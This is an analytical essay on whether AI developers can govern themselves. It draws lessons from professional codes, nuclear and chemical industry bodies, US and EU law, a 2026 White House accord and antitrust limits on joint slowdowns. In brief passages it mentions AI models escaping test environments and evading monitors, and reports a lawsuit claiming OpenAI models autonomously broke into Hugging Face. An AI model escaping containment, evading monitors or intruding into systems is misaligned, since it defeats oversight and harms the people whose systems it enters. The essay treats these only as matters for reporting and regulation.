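The nuclear companies had most of the advantages that the chemical companies lacked. The nuclear industry had few companies, an accident at one would hurt them all, inspectors could measure how well each plant was run, and a regulator could close plants. AI developers share some of these advantages.

The chief executives of the leading developers could fit into one room, but the wider industry is too large for that. Twenty companies, including several Chinese ones, signed the Seoul pledge, and anyone can modify a powerful open-weight model after its release. An institute limited to the leaders could still be useful, because they usually encounter new dangers first, but it would face INPO's problem with start-ups almost immediately.

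It is less clear that AI companies share a reputation. If one company's model helped to cause a catastrophe, legislators would probably restrict all of them, as chemical companies feared after Bhopal. But rivals can gain from smaller scandals. When OpenAI's Pentagon contract angered some of its users, downloads of Claude rose. Competition also makes it harder for AI companies to cooperate. American nuclear utilities mostly served separate territories, and King and Lenox note that government regulation limited competition between them, which made it easier to share lessons and inspectors. An OpenAI engineer lent out to inspect Anthropic would see a direct competitor's plans.

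Harm from AI is also harder to measure. Chemical factories have to report their releases by weight, and without those reports nobody could have shown that Responsible Care was failing. AI has no equivalent measure for its worst risks, and waiting to count disasters would defeat the purpose of preventing them. Nuclear inspectors faced the same difficulty, so they tracked warning signs such as emergency shutdowns. AI developers could report how often a model escapes a test environment, evades a monitor or gives forbidden help to testers. But a company that looked harder would find more of these incidents, so the figures would need common definitions and outside checks before anyone could use them to compare companies.

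The largest difference from nuclear power is that no American agency licenses advanced AI models as the NRC licenses reactors, although California can enforce its law on safety frameworks. If peer inspectors found the equivalent of Peach Bottom at an AI company, they could complain to its chief executive and embarrass him in front of his rivals, but they could not call on a regulator with the power to switch the model off.

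## What professional codes do to individual conduct and to professional interests

Professional codes are for individuals, unlike the codes of chemical makers, nuclear utilities and clothing brands, which are for companies. A professional code can fail because an engineer, doctor or banker ignores it, or because the profession wrote it to protect its own income or influence.

### Does reading a code change a decision?

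The most direct test in computing found that showing people a code of ethics had no effect on their decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short stories about dilemmas at work and asked them to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM's code of ethics, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. For each story, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

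Among both students and professionals, the answers of those who had the ethical code did not differ significantly on any story from the answers of those who did not. One story concerned software that cheats on an official test, as Volkswagen's did when it detected an emissions inspection. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had the code and 21 of the 56 who did not were willing to write such software.

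The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. In a story about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals with the code chose one of the two actions, compared with 50% of those without it. Even this gap was not significant after the researchers corrected for running many tests. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measured only what the code's text adds to a general appeal. Participants also only said what they would do, and they faced no deadline or angry manager. A code might matter less under that pressure, or it might matter more because an engineer could cite it when refusing.

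News of the Volkswagen scandal seemed to influence students more than the code did. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal would write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 would. The researchers did not randomly assign who knew about the scandal, so these students may already have cared more about ethics. Still, McNamara and colleagues reasonably suggest showing developers how their decisions resemble notorious ones.

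### Bankers under oath

Since 2015 Dutch law has required all bank employees to swear or promise, among other things, to make the customer's interests central. The oath is not self-imposed, but it reads much like a professional code, and researchers have studied it in real conversations. Loonen and Rutgers point out in *Swearing to be a Good Banker* (2016) that the government had no empirical study behind the law. According to DutchNews' *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (2016), they interviewed 800 bankers and found that trust in the oath was not very high.

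In *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, Weitzel and Kirchler (2022) tested the oath by sending 51 trained auditors, posing as customers, to 201 branches of two large banks. Each customer wanted an €8,000 car and had €12,000 in savings. They could pay for the car outright and still keep the reserve of about €3,800 that a Dutch budgeting institute advised, so a loan would mainly benefit the bank. In a third of the visits, the customer began by asking what the banker's oath was for. In another third, the customer complained that their own bank put profits first and asked how this one protected its clients.

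| How the customer began | Advisers who recommended the loan more strongly than the savings |
|---|---|
| With the request for advice | 31 of 67 (46%) |
| With a question about clients' interests | 24 of 67 (36%) |
| With a question about the oath | 20 of 67 (30%) |

Only the question about the oath made a statistically significant difference. Weitzel and Kirchler conclude that mentioning the oath does more than draw attention to customers' interests, but the two questions produced results only four advisers apart. Advisers may also have thought that a customer who knew about the oath was more likely to complain. The improvement was also modest in that the average strength of the advice hardly changed. The clearest shift was towards neutrality, with 12 advisers favouring neither option instead of 3.

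The experiment tested a reminder of the oath, not the oath itself, because the law required all these advisers to have taken it. Without a reminder, nearly half still put the loan first. Dutch regulators and policy experts predicted that the reminder would reduce this share by 26 percentage points, but it fell by 16.

Reminding bankers of their profession may make them less honest. Chicago Booth Review's *How banking industry breeds dishonesty* (2015) describes an experiment in which 208 bank employees could earn up to $200. They tossed coins in private and reported the results, so nobody could catch an individual cheat. Those who had first answered questions about their jobs reported winning about 58% of tosses. The others reported winning 51.6%, according to Scientific American's *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat*, close to the 50% expected from honest reporting. The researchers blamed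 the culture of banking and recommended a professional oath.

LSE's *After 2008 the reputation of bankers took a nosedive* (2019) describes a repeat of the experiment with 1,282 participants that did not reproduce the result. But only two of the 27 institutions that the second team approached agreed to take part, and LSE notes that these may have been the more honest ones. Together, the two experiments suggest that a reminder of one's profession has different effects in different workplaces, but they don't establish that banking makes people dishonest.

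### Reminders, sanctions and bosses

Research on companies' own codes is more encouraging, though much of it is weak. *An Updated Inquiry into the Study of Corporate Codes of Ethics* (Babri, Davidson and Helin, 2019) reviewed 100 studies, 36 of which dealt with effects. Most of the 36 reported somewhat positive effects, usually under certain conditions, but most also relied on people's perceptions. In one survey, American business leaders whose firms had a code were less likely to find bribery acceptable. However, only 12% of those contacted replied, and firms whose leaders already opposed bribery may have been more likely to write a code.

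An experiment with 80 managers in Germany, which Babri and colleagues also describe, comes closer to the situation of an engineer under pressure. The managers had to make a hiring decision in which a supervisor wanted them to discriminate, contrary to the company's code. Knowing the supervisor's wishes affected their decisions. The experimenters concluded that codes become "toothless tigers" unless companies actively enforce them and make them part of everyday practice.

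Enforcement also seems to explain a change at four Chinese toy factories that supplied foreign companies. When a researcher interviewed workers outside the gates in 2004, the factories were deceiving auditors and largely ignoring their customers' codes. Five years later, after more monitoring and outside pressure, workers' conditions had improved substantially.

Differences between the studies help reconcile these results. The software developers read a general text that nobody would enforce, and many of its principles did not resolve the dilemma. The bankers heard about the oath from the person their advice would affect, and one of its clauses practically answered the question they faced. A disciplinary body also enforces the Dutch oath. A code probably changes conduct most when it settles the case at hand and the reader expects somebody to notice a breach, and least when the reader's own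 boss wants the breach.

### What doctors and lawyers have that AI developers lack

Medicine and law have arrangements that supply some of these conditions.

| | Doctors | Lawyers | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to work | State licence | Admission to the bar | None needed |
| Worst professional penalty | Loss of the licence | Disbarment | Expulsion from a society they need not belong to |
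| Main duty | To the patient | To the client, with duties to the court | To the employer |
| Training | Medical school and supervised practice | Usually a law degree and an exam | Many different backgrounds |

Lists of AI principles resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argues that this resemblance is misleadingly reassuring, because the medical principles depend on four things that AI development lacks. The first is a common aim, the patient's health, together with a fiduciary duty (a legal duty to put another person's interests first). The others are a long professional history, tested methods for turning principles into practice, and penalties for those who ignore them.

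The third point is about method. Doctors usually apply a principle such as respect for the patient's autonomy by following hospital policies, consent procedures and earlier cases in which other people have already worked out what the principle requires. But a developer whose company promises "fairness" has to decide what it means. Suppose 60 qualified men and 40 qualified women apply for 50 jobs. A hiring tool that accepts half of each group picks 30 men and 20 women. One that picks 25 of each accepts 42% of the qualified men and 63% of the qualified women. Each tool is fair by one common definition and unfair by the other, so two companies could adopt the same principle and build tools that select different people.

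Responsibility is also harder to assign in AI development than in medicine. Alpsancar (2023), in *What is AI Ethics?*, notes that when a doctor prescribes a drug, the link between the decision and its effect on the patient is fairly clear. AI development involves many people, often in several countries, and the same scoring program may be used in advertising, lending or hiring, so a developer may never learn whom a design decision hurt.

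### Would licences help?

Some critics conclude that AI principles are worthless. Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, calls them "toothless" because breaking them has no consequences. Alpsancar uses the same word and cites the experiment with the ACM's code in support. But that experiment tested a code without enforcement, so it provides little evidence on whether a code with penalties would also fail.

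The researcher Elizabeth Seger offers a milder reply to Mittelstadt. According to the Prindle Institute's summary (2022), she argues that the practices Mittelstadt finds missing need a "start-point", which principles can provide. Medical history partly supports her. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, dealt only with professional conduct, and it has since grown into detailed guidance on many practices. But this took more than a century, and several of the most important changes in medical ethics followed atrocities. Principles may be a necessary beginning, but they don't guarantee that a profession will develop the practices it needs before harm occurs.

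Mittelstadt proposes licensing developers, starting with those who work on high-risk systems such as face recognition for the police. Strümke and colleagues, who also favour medicine's model, argue that it would help companies as well as employees. If no company could find developers willing to do unethical work, none would have to fear a rival that did it. The argument is sound, but it works only if almost every capable developer in every country accepts the same rule, because a company needs only a small team of developers who reject it to get round it.

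A licence would not give an engineer control of her employer's business. Mittelstadt worries that professional codes steer attention towards unethical individuals and away from unethical organisations. An engineer who could lose her licence might refuse to hide a failed safety test, but she could do much less about a decision to sell a legal product that she thinks the world would be better without.

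Licences do not guarantee good conduct either. From 1932 to 1972, doctors of the US Public Health Service observed hundreds of Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, and withheld treatment, even after penicillin had become the standard cure. These doctors had the training, the professional tradition and the duty to patients that AI developers lack. The study ended only after a journalist exposed it. Congress then passed a law in 1974 that led to compulsory outside review of research on people. Much of the strength of medical ethics comes from state licensing and laws like this one, which doctors did not impose on themselves.

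### The psychologists' guidelines on interrogation

Psychologists in the United States also need licences, and their main association has an enforceable ethics code. The association still wrote guidelines that suited a powerful employer.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, military psychologists advised interrogators at Guantánamo Bay and elsewhere. In June 2005 the American Psychological Association (APA) gathered a task force to decide whether such work was ethical. Six of its nine voting members had ties to the military or the intelligence agencies. After one weekend, the task force concluded that psychologists could help with national security interrogations, provided they took no part in torture or other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. The APA's board adopted the task force's guidelines within days, using emergency powers instead of waiting for the association's larger council.

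The guidelines banned torture but did not name forbidden techniques, such as sleep deprivation or painful positions, and government lawyers were interpreting the legal ban narrowly. Since 2002 the APA's ethics code had also let psychologists obey the law when they could not resolve a conflict between the law and the code. A psychologist who took part in something government lawyers had approved therefore had a ready defence. In 2008 the APA's members voted to keep psychologists out of sites that violated international law, unless they worked for the detainees or for an independent human rights group. The leadership did not make this rule enforceable through the ethics code.

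In a 2014 book, the journalist James Risen accused the APA of helping the government justify abusive interrogations. The board hired David Hoffman, a lawyer and former federal prosecutor, to investigate. In July 2015 he reported that APA officials, above all the ethics director, Stephen Behnke, had colluded with Pentagon officials to keep the guidelines no stricter than the Pentagon's own. In his view, their main motive was to win favour with the Defense Department, which employed many psychologists and paid for research. Hoffman found no evidence that the officials knew of abusive interrogations then under way, but concluded that they had deliberately avoided finding out. He also found that the APA had mishandled ethics complaints to protect prominent military and intelligence psychologists.

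A month later the APA's council voted 156 to 1 to bar psychologists from national security interrogations. By the end of the year the military had begun withdrawing psychologists from work with detainees at Guantánamo. The APA's clear prohibition thus affected even a customer as powerful as the Pentagon.

Behnke and several others whom Hoffman accused rejected his findings and in 2017 sued him, his law firm and the APA for defamation. They argued that military policies already forbade abuse by 2005, that Hoffman had disregarded those policies, and that matching the guidelines to them was therefore no concession. They described their contacts with the Pentagon as ordinary consultation, and said that military psychologists had worked to prevent abuse.

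If they are right about the policies, Hoffman was too harsh about their motives, and the guidelines may have done less damage than he implied. But this would not justify how the APA wrote the guidelines. Most of the voting members had ties to the institution they were judging. And if the Pentagon already forbade the worst techniques, the APA could have listed them in its own code without giving up much, and the prohibitions would have stayed in force if the Pentagon later reversed its policy.

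For about ten years, the APA's guidelines protected detainees poorly while serving the association's own interests fairly well. The APA rewrote them only when the scandal made them a liability to the association. AI developers that write their own rules on military use have a similar conflict of interest if they hope to keep the military as a customer.

### Engineers' fees and doctors' advertisements

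The psychologists' guidelines demanded too little of the profession, but other professional codes have harmed the public by demanding a lot of their members.

The National Society of Professional Engineers used to forbid its members to compete on price. A client had to choose an engineer on reputation and ability before discussing the fee. If the two could not agree, the client could turn to another engineer, but could not compare offers from several. The society said the rule protected the public, because engineers who had to underbid each other would cut corners and design unsafe or wasteful structures.

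This argument has some merit. Suppose an engineer charges $500,000 to design a $10 million bridge, and a competitor offers to do it for $400,000 by skipping calculations that would have saved $300,000 worth of steel. A client who takes the cheaper offer loses $200,000 overall. If the skipped calculations concerned safety, the people who cross the bridge bear the risk without having any say in the choice.

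In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the society's ban on competitive bidding violated the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. The ban applied to all projects, whether simple or complicated, and to all clients, whether experienced or naive. The Court held that competitors may not defend an agreement to suppress competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful, since Congress had already settled that question. It therefore did not decide whether price competition makes bridges less safe. The Court left room for ethical rules that regulate and promote competition, which might include a rule against deceptive bids.

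Congress had adopted a similar method in the Brooks Act of 1972, which requires federal agencies to choose engineers by qualifications and negotiate the price afterwards. The engineers' idea may therefore have been good for some projects. But voters can remove the legislators responsible for the Act, and private clients remain free to ask for bids. The society had imposed the method on everyone, and its own members collected the higher fees.

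The American Medical Association's ethical code similarly discouraged doctors from advertising for patients, on the grounds that patients could not judge medical claims and that commercial rivalry would damage trust. In 1979 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered the association to stop restricting truthful advertising, though the association could still act against false or deceptive advertisements. The order also targeted rules that discouraged doctors from working for a salary under certain contracts, which had hindered cheaper forms of medical care. The Supreme Court divided equally on the case in 1982, which left the order largely in place.

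Research on eyeglasses gives some idea of how such restrictions affect prices. The economist Lee Benham compared 1963 prices across American states and found that glasses cost about a quarter more where the law banned advertising for them. A later FTC study of optometrists found that places with advertising had lower prices and, on average, no worse care. Neither study examined doctors, whose work is harder for patients to judge, so the figures are only a rough guide.

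In both cases a narrower rule would have dealt with the danger the profession described. A ban on misleading advertisements protects patients, while a ban on all advertisements also protects established doctors from newcomers. When a code costs its members nothing or raises their income, outsiders have good reason to ask whether a narrower rule would do. But a profitable rule can still be useful, since nuclear utilities also profited from keeping their reactors safe.

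Licensing AI developers would raise the same difficulty, because whoever controlled admission could keep out competitors or write standards that only the largest companies could afford to meet. Antitrust law might restrain a private association that did this, as it restrained the engineers, but it could also hinder agreements among AI developers to slow down.

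## How law turns a voluntary code into an obligation

The engineers' and doctors' associations got into legal trouble because their codes restrained competition, but an AI developer is more likely to get into trouble for doing less than its code promised. A member of the public usually can't sue a company just for abandoning a published policy, because the policy is not a contract. Whoever brings a case has to show that the policy misled customers or investors, or that a statute required the company to follow it.

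| Law | Who can bring a case | What they have to show | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection law | State attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and some customers | A statement likely to mislead customers about something that matters to them | Varies by state. In Florida, up to $10,000 per willful violation |
| Securities law | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Usually a false statement of fact, made knowingly or recklessly, that cost investors money | Mainly damages for the fall in the share price |
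| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general | A large developer did not publish or follow its framework, or made false statements about it | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The state attorney general | Similar failures | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | A breach of the Act's duties for general-purpose models | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

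### Promises that mislead customers

A company can break consumer law by breaking a promise it made voluntarily. In 1998 the FTC accused GeoCities, which hosted personal websites, of passing on users' details after promising not to, and the company settled. No general federal law required GeoCities to have a privacy policy, but once it had published one, customers could rely on it.

A court has applied the same reasoning to a company's claims about its ethics. In the 1990s Nike answered critics of its suppliers' factories in letters and press releases, claiming that the factories treated workers well. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued, and in 2002 the state's Supreme Court held that Nike could be liable if these statements were false. Nike settled for $1.5 million before any court decided whether they were false. California has since limited such suits to people who lost money or property,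 so Kasky could not bring the same case today.

Several states are now using consumer law against OpenAI. Florida sued first, in June 2026. Its complaint names Altman personally and has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). At least eight other states sued in October. They accuse the company of hurting children and deceiving adults, and say its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it has built protections for children and will keep improving them.

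OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* explains that a violation is willful if the company should have known its conduct was deceptive, so Florida does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. The maximum penalty depends on what a court counts as one violation. It would be $500,000 if the court counted 50 misleading advertisements and $10 billion if it counted a million misled customers.

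These suits mostly concern how safe ChatGPT is for the people who use it. Consumer law is less suited to promises about catastrophic risk. If OpenAI falsely claimed to have tested whether a model could help someone build biological weapons, a court might doubt that the claim affected anyone's decision to subscribe. Like the market, consumer law protects customers better than it protects other people.

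### Why investors seldom win over a code of ethics

Investors may struggle to enforce a safety promise, even though they care about anything that moves the share price, because American courts have often found codes of ethics too vague to mislead them.

In 2010 Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned after the company concluded that he had broken its standards of conduct, partly by filing inaccurate expense reports. The share price fell, and a union pension fund sued, arguing that the company had misled investors by promoting the standards while Hurd was violating them. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), a federal appeals court rejected the claim. The court called such a code "inherently aspirational", meaning that the code describes how a company wants its people to behave without asserting that they all do.

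*Singh v. Cigna* (2019) concerned statements closer to those in a safety framework. The health insurer had told investors that it had policies and procedures for complying with the rules of Medicare, the federal health programme for older people. Regulators later found serious failings and temporarily barred it from enrolling new customers in some plans. Another appeals court held that the statements were too general for a reasonable investor to rely on.

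Both rulings make sense, since otherwise a company would risk a lawsuit whenever an employee broke its code. But they also give companies a reason to write vague codes. OpenAI's statement "We build for safety at every step" would probably not make it liable in court, while a promise to finish a named test before every release would be much easier to prove false.

Specific statements in a code can create liability. In 2018 a federal judge let investors sue Signet, a jewellery company, over a code that said it made employment decisions solely on merit. The investors alleged that managers had demanded sex in return for promotion, which directly contradicted the code. Signet later paid $240 million to settle this and other claims.

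The risk grows when a developer sells shares to the public. Investors who buy newly issued shares generally don't have to prove intent when they sue over an important falsehood in the company's registration documents. This gives companies a reason to be frank about danger. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Anthropic's leaked prospectus warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning informs investors, but it also makes it harder for them to argue later that they weren't told about the risk.

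Even a successful investor suit compensates only investors. If a company skipped a safety test, released its model early and saw its shares rise, its shareholders would have lost nothing, whatever the danger to everyone else.

### Laws that make a company follow its own framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, removes the need to prove that somebody relied on a promise. It applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not make materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers.

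SB 53 requires the framework to cover subjects such as thresholds, safeguards and internal governance, but it doesn't set the thresholds or require a promise to pause. A company can therefore comply by writing weak rules and following them, but it breaks the law if it writes strict rules and falls short of them.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident, and it creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated the ban's removal.

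The European Union sets more of the content itself. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do this. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

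Signatories send their safety frameworks to the Commission's AI Office but often need to publish only a summary or nothing at all. The regulator may therefore know much more than the public. Mistral signed the code but had published no framework by June 2026, so outsiders could not easily tell whether it had broken the code, had filed something privately or had no model covered by the safety chapter.

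The penalties are likely to differ greatly in their effect. In the earlier example, a company stood to gain $1 billion from breaking its promise, and had an even chance of being noticed and losing trust worth $1.8 billion. The expected cost of a breach was therefore $0.9 billion. One Californian fine of $1 million would add only $0.5 million to that, so the company would still break its promise. If the company had a turnover of $30 billion, the maximum European fine would be $900 million. That would raise the expected cost to $1.35 billion, enough to make the company keep its promise.

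California's law may work better by exposing breaches than by punishing them. If incident reports and whistleblower protections raised the chance of discovery from 50% to 60%, the company's expected loss from damaged trust would rise to $1.08 billion, and it would keep its promise even without a fine.

No penalty against a major developer under SB 53 appears to have become public, but at least one developer has been accused of breaking the law. In February 2026, the Midas Project complained about OpenAI's launch of a model rated High in cybersecurity, arguing that the company had violated SB 53 by omitting safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. The dispute shows that vague wording can protect a company even when a statute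 makes the text binding.

OpenAI also faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. The suit relies mainly on a California law against computer intrusion, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The plaintiffs also cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying the models acted autonomously. They have to use SB 53 indirectly because only the attorney general can seek its penalties.

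Congress could override, or pre-empt, the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes two proposals for federal rules from early June 2026: OpenAI's blueprint and a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. By the end of September, according to Duball, Congress was at an impasse and Trump still opposed federal legislation. If Congress overrode SB 53 without imposing a similar federal duty, the frameworks it requires would become voluntary again.

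### One document for the law and another for everything else

Companies have responded by separating what the law requires from what they choose to do. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework serves the same purpose. OpenAI says its older Preparedness Framework also covers "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements".

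Companies have reasonable grounds for keeping the two documents separate. Regulators need a document that follows the structure of the law, and a company may want to try a new safeguard without risking a fine if it doesn't work. But the separation also lets a company decide which of its promises the state can enforce under SB 53. If a pause commitment appears only in the voluntary document, the attorney general may have trouble showing that the company had a legal duty to pause.

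The law partly covers the voluntary document, because SB 53 also forbids false statements about catastrophic risk. A company that announced a pause and secretly continued training might break that rule, whichever document contained the promise, but one that openly abandoned the promise probably would not.

### A "morally binding" accord

On 29 September 2026 the White House obtained new voluntary promises from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's four layers of controls and notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

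At first the accord had no deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed on some at a meeting with officials on 3 December. SpaceX now appears in place of xAI.

| What the accord calls for | Deadline | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment and prevent unintended hacking | Plan by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | How strict the minimum will be |
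| An internal team that checks these controls | 31 December 2026 | Whether it can stop a release |
| An independent outside auditor | Hired by 31 December 2026 | Whether outsiders will see the findings |
| An independent board committee that oversees the work | The companies "will aim" to have it meet by 31 January 2027 | Whether it will have staff and authority of its own |

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Outsiders should be able to check by early January whether each company has hired an auditor, which makes the accord easier to verify than most of the 2023 White House pledges. But a company could meet the hiring deadline with a firm that reports only to its managers.

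The accord may also change less than it appears to. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the signatories had already adopted several of the practices. OpenAI had a board-level safety committee before the Hugging Face break-in. Duball cites a New York Times report from the day of the signing that OpenAI employees had raised concerns about cybersecurity months before the break-in and that the company had ignored them. If that is right, OpenAI lacked a rule that made managers act on their employees' warnings.

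Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but says other questions about governing AI remain unanswered. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta used the same words. David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the harm.

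Laws against deception could still give the accord some legal force. A company that falsely claimed to have hired an independent auditor would be making a specific statement of fact, unlike the aspirations in the Hewlett-Packard case. A state attorney general might then have a case, as might investors if the company had sold them shares. Federal action looks less likely. Duball noticed that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI.

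### Three designs for a regulator

The heads of three leading developers have each proposed something stronger than the accord. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares their plans.

| | Hassabis | Amodei | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | FINRA, which regulates American brokers | The Federal Aviation Administration | The International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Who would run it | An industry-funded body under federal supervision | A federal agency | A forum of countries led by the United States |
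| Power at the start | Voluntary tests before release | Could block a release | Could certify companies, countries and standards |
| Later or further power | Tests could become compulsory for access to the American market | None needed | Could deny access to advanced models and markets |

Hassabis published his proposal in July 2026. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, explains that companies would submit their most advanced models at least 30 days before release. Independent experts and the open-source community would have seats on the board. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the idea, Altman and Musk called it thoughtful, and even Sacks thought it better than direct government regulation. Kahn also relays a Bloomberg report that the White House was considering such a body under the SEC. It would sit there because the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers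 to a self-regulatory body.

FINRA has more power than any association described so far. Almost every brokerage that deals with the public must belong to it, so a firm can't escape a penalty by resigning, as a chemical company could. FINRA can also fine a member or bar an individual from the industry. But Kahn reports serious complaints about how it uses this power. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labeled none, although a consultancy that advises lawyers suing brokerages found at least 13 that seemed to deserve it.

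FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary records, which the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used to study misconduct across the industry. They found that about 7% of financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that many who lost their jobs over it soon found work at another firm. The study shows that the system tolerates a lot of misconduct, but also that the public can learn a lot about it.

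Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, argue that industry funding also creates conflicts of interest. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, which undermined trust in the ratings. FINRA tries to limit such conflicts by giving public representatives a majority on its board. Nguyen and colleagues would go further. They would have companies pay for shared testing equipment, but use only money from outside the industry to fund decisions about what counts as safe. They also want to tie funding to guaranteed access for evaluators, since companies now decide what evaluators may see for each release.

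American law may also limit Hassabis's plan. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington found that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private body may not exercise government power without supervision. An AI body that could block releases might face the same limit. Such a review would protect companies from an unfair rival on the board, but it would also delay urgent decisions.

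Amodei's agency would not have this problem, and it could bind a careless company from the first day. But it would also give officials great power over companies, which they could abuse. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that in June 2026 the government effectively took two of Anthropic's models off the market by subjecting them to export controls. An administration that was willing to punish Anthropic for its limits on military use might also delay its models for reasons unrelated to safety. An agency would therefore need published criteria and quick appeals to the courts. But the government will not publish the rules for its existing voluntary review of models before release, Forlini reports.

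Altman's forum addresses foreign developers, whom the other two plans reach only if those developers want American customers. Its main leverage would be access to American models and markets. That leverage is weaker against China, where the developer Moonshot released a model in July that nearly matched the best American ones.

All three plans could also burden small companies more than large ones. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers and security teams that certification would require. A rule limited to the most powerful models would reduce this problem, though it would leave weaker models unchecked.

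*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body of their own in September. OpenAI was also backing the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require leading developers to give outside evaluators access to their development work. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that evaluators alone cannot change companies' behaviour, and that companies must also have a duty to fix the problems evaluators find. No standards body appears to have started work by early December.

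### When rivals may not agree to slow down

A joint promise between competitors carries a legal risk that a single company's code doesn't. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay new models restricts what customers can buy. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States, the Supreme Court refused to let competitors defend an agreement that limited competition by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers who said that racing makes models unsafe would make much the same argument.

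The government can prosecute serious antitrust violations as crimes, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and prison for its managers. Customers can also sue for three times their losses. If a joint delay caused customers to overpay by $2 billion, the companies could owe $6 billion. At the White House, Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that developers were "moving together as one". That is harmless as a remark about safety, but a plaintiff would quote it if prices later rose.

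The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Sharing information about a security flaw or developing a common test is fairly safe, because each company can still decide when to release its models. An agreement that nobody will release a new model before June is much riskier, even if everyone signs it for good reasons. A promise not to release a model that fails a shared test falls in between. A court would probably ask whether the test measures danger fairly and whether a less restrictive rule would have worked.

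Companies can reduce the antitrust risk in several ways. Each can adopt a pause rule separately, since similar conduct without an agreement is usually legal. They can ask the Justice Department for its view before they start. The law also generally protects joint petitions to the government, so companies can together ask it to impose a slowdown, as the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" did. A statute ordering the slowdown would be safest, since the companies would be obeying the law instead of a private agreement.

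Antitrust law gives a cautious lawyer a reason to object if developers want to promise one another to slow down, even though such a promise would solve the problem of rivals overtaking a developer that slows down alone. The law probably isn't the main reason that developers have not slowed down together, since they also distrust one another and stand to lose a great deal of money. It also protects the public, because companies could use a safety agreement to keep prices high or newcomers out.

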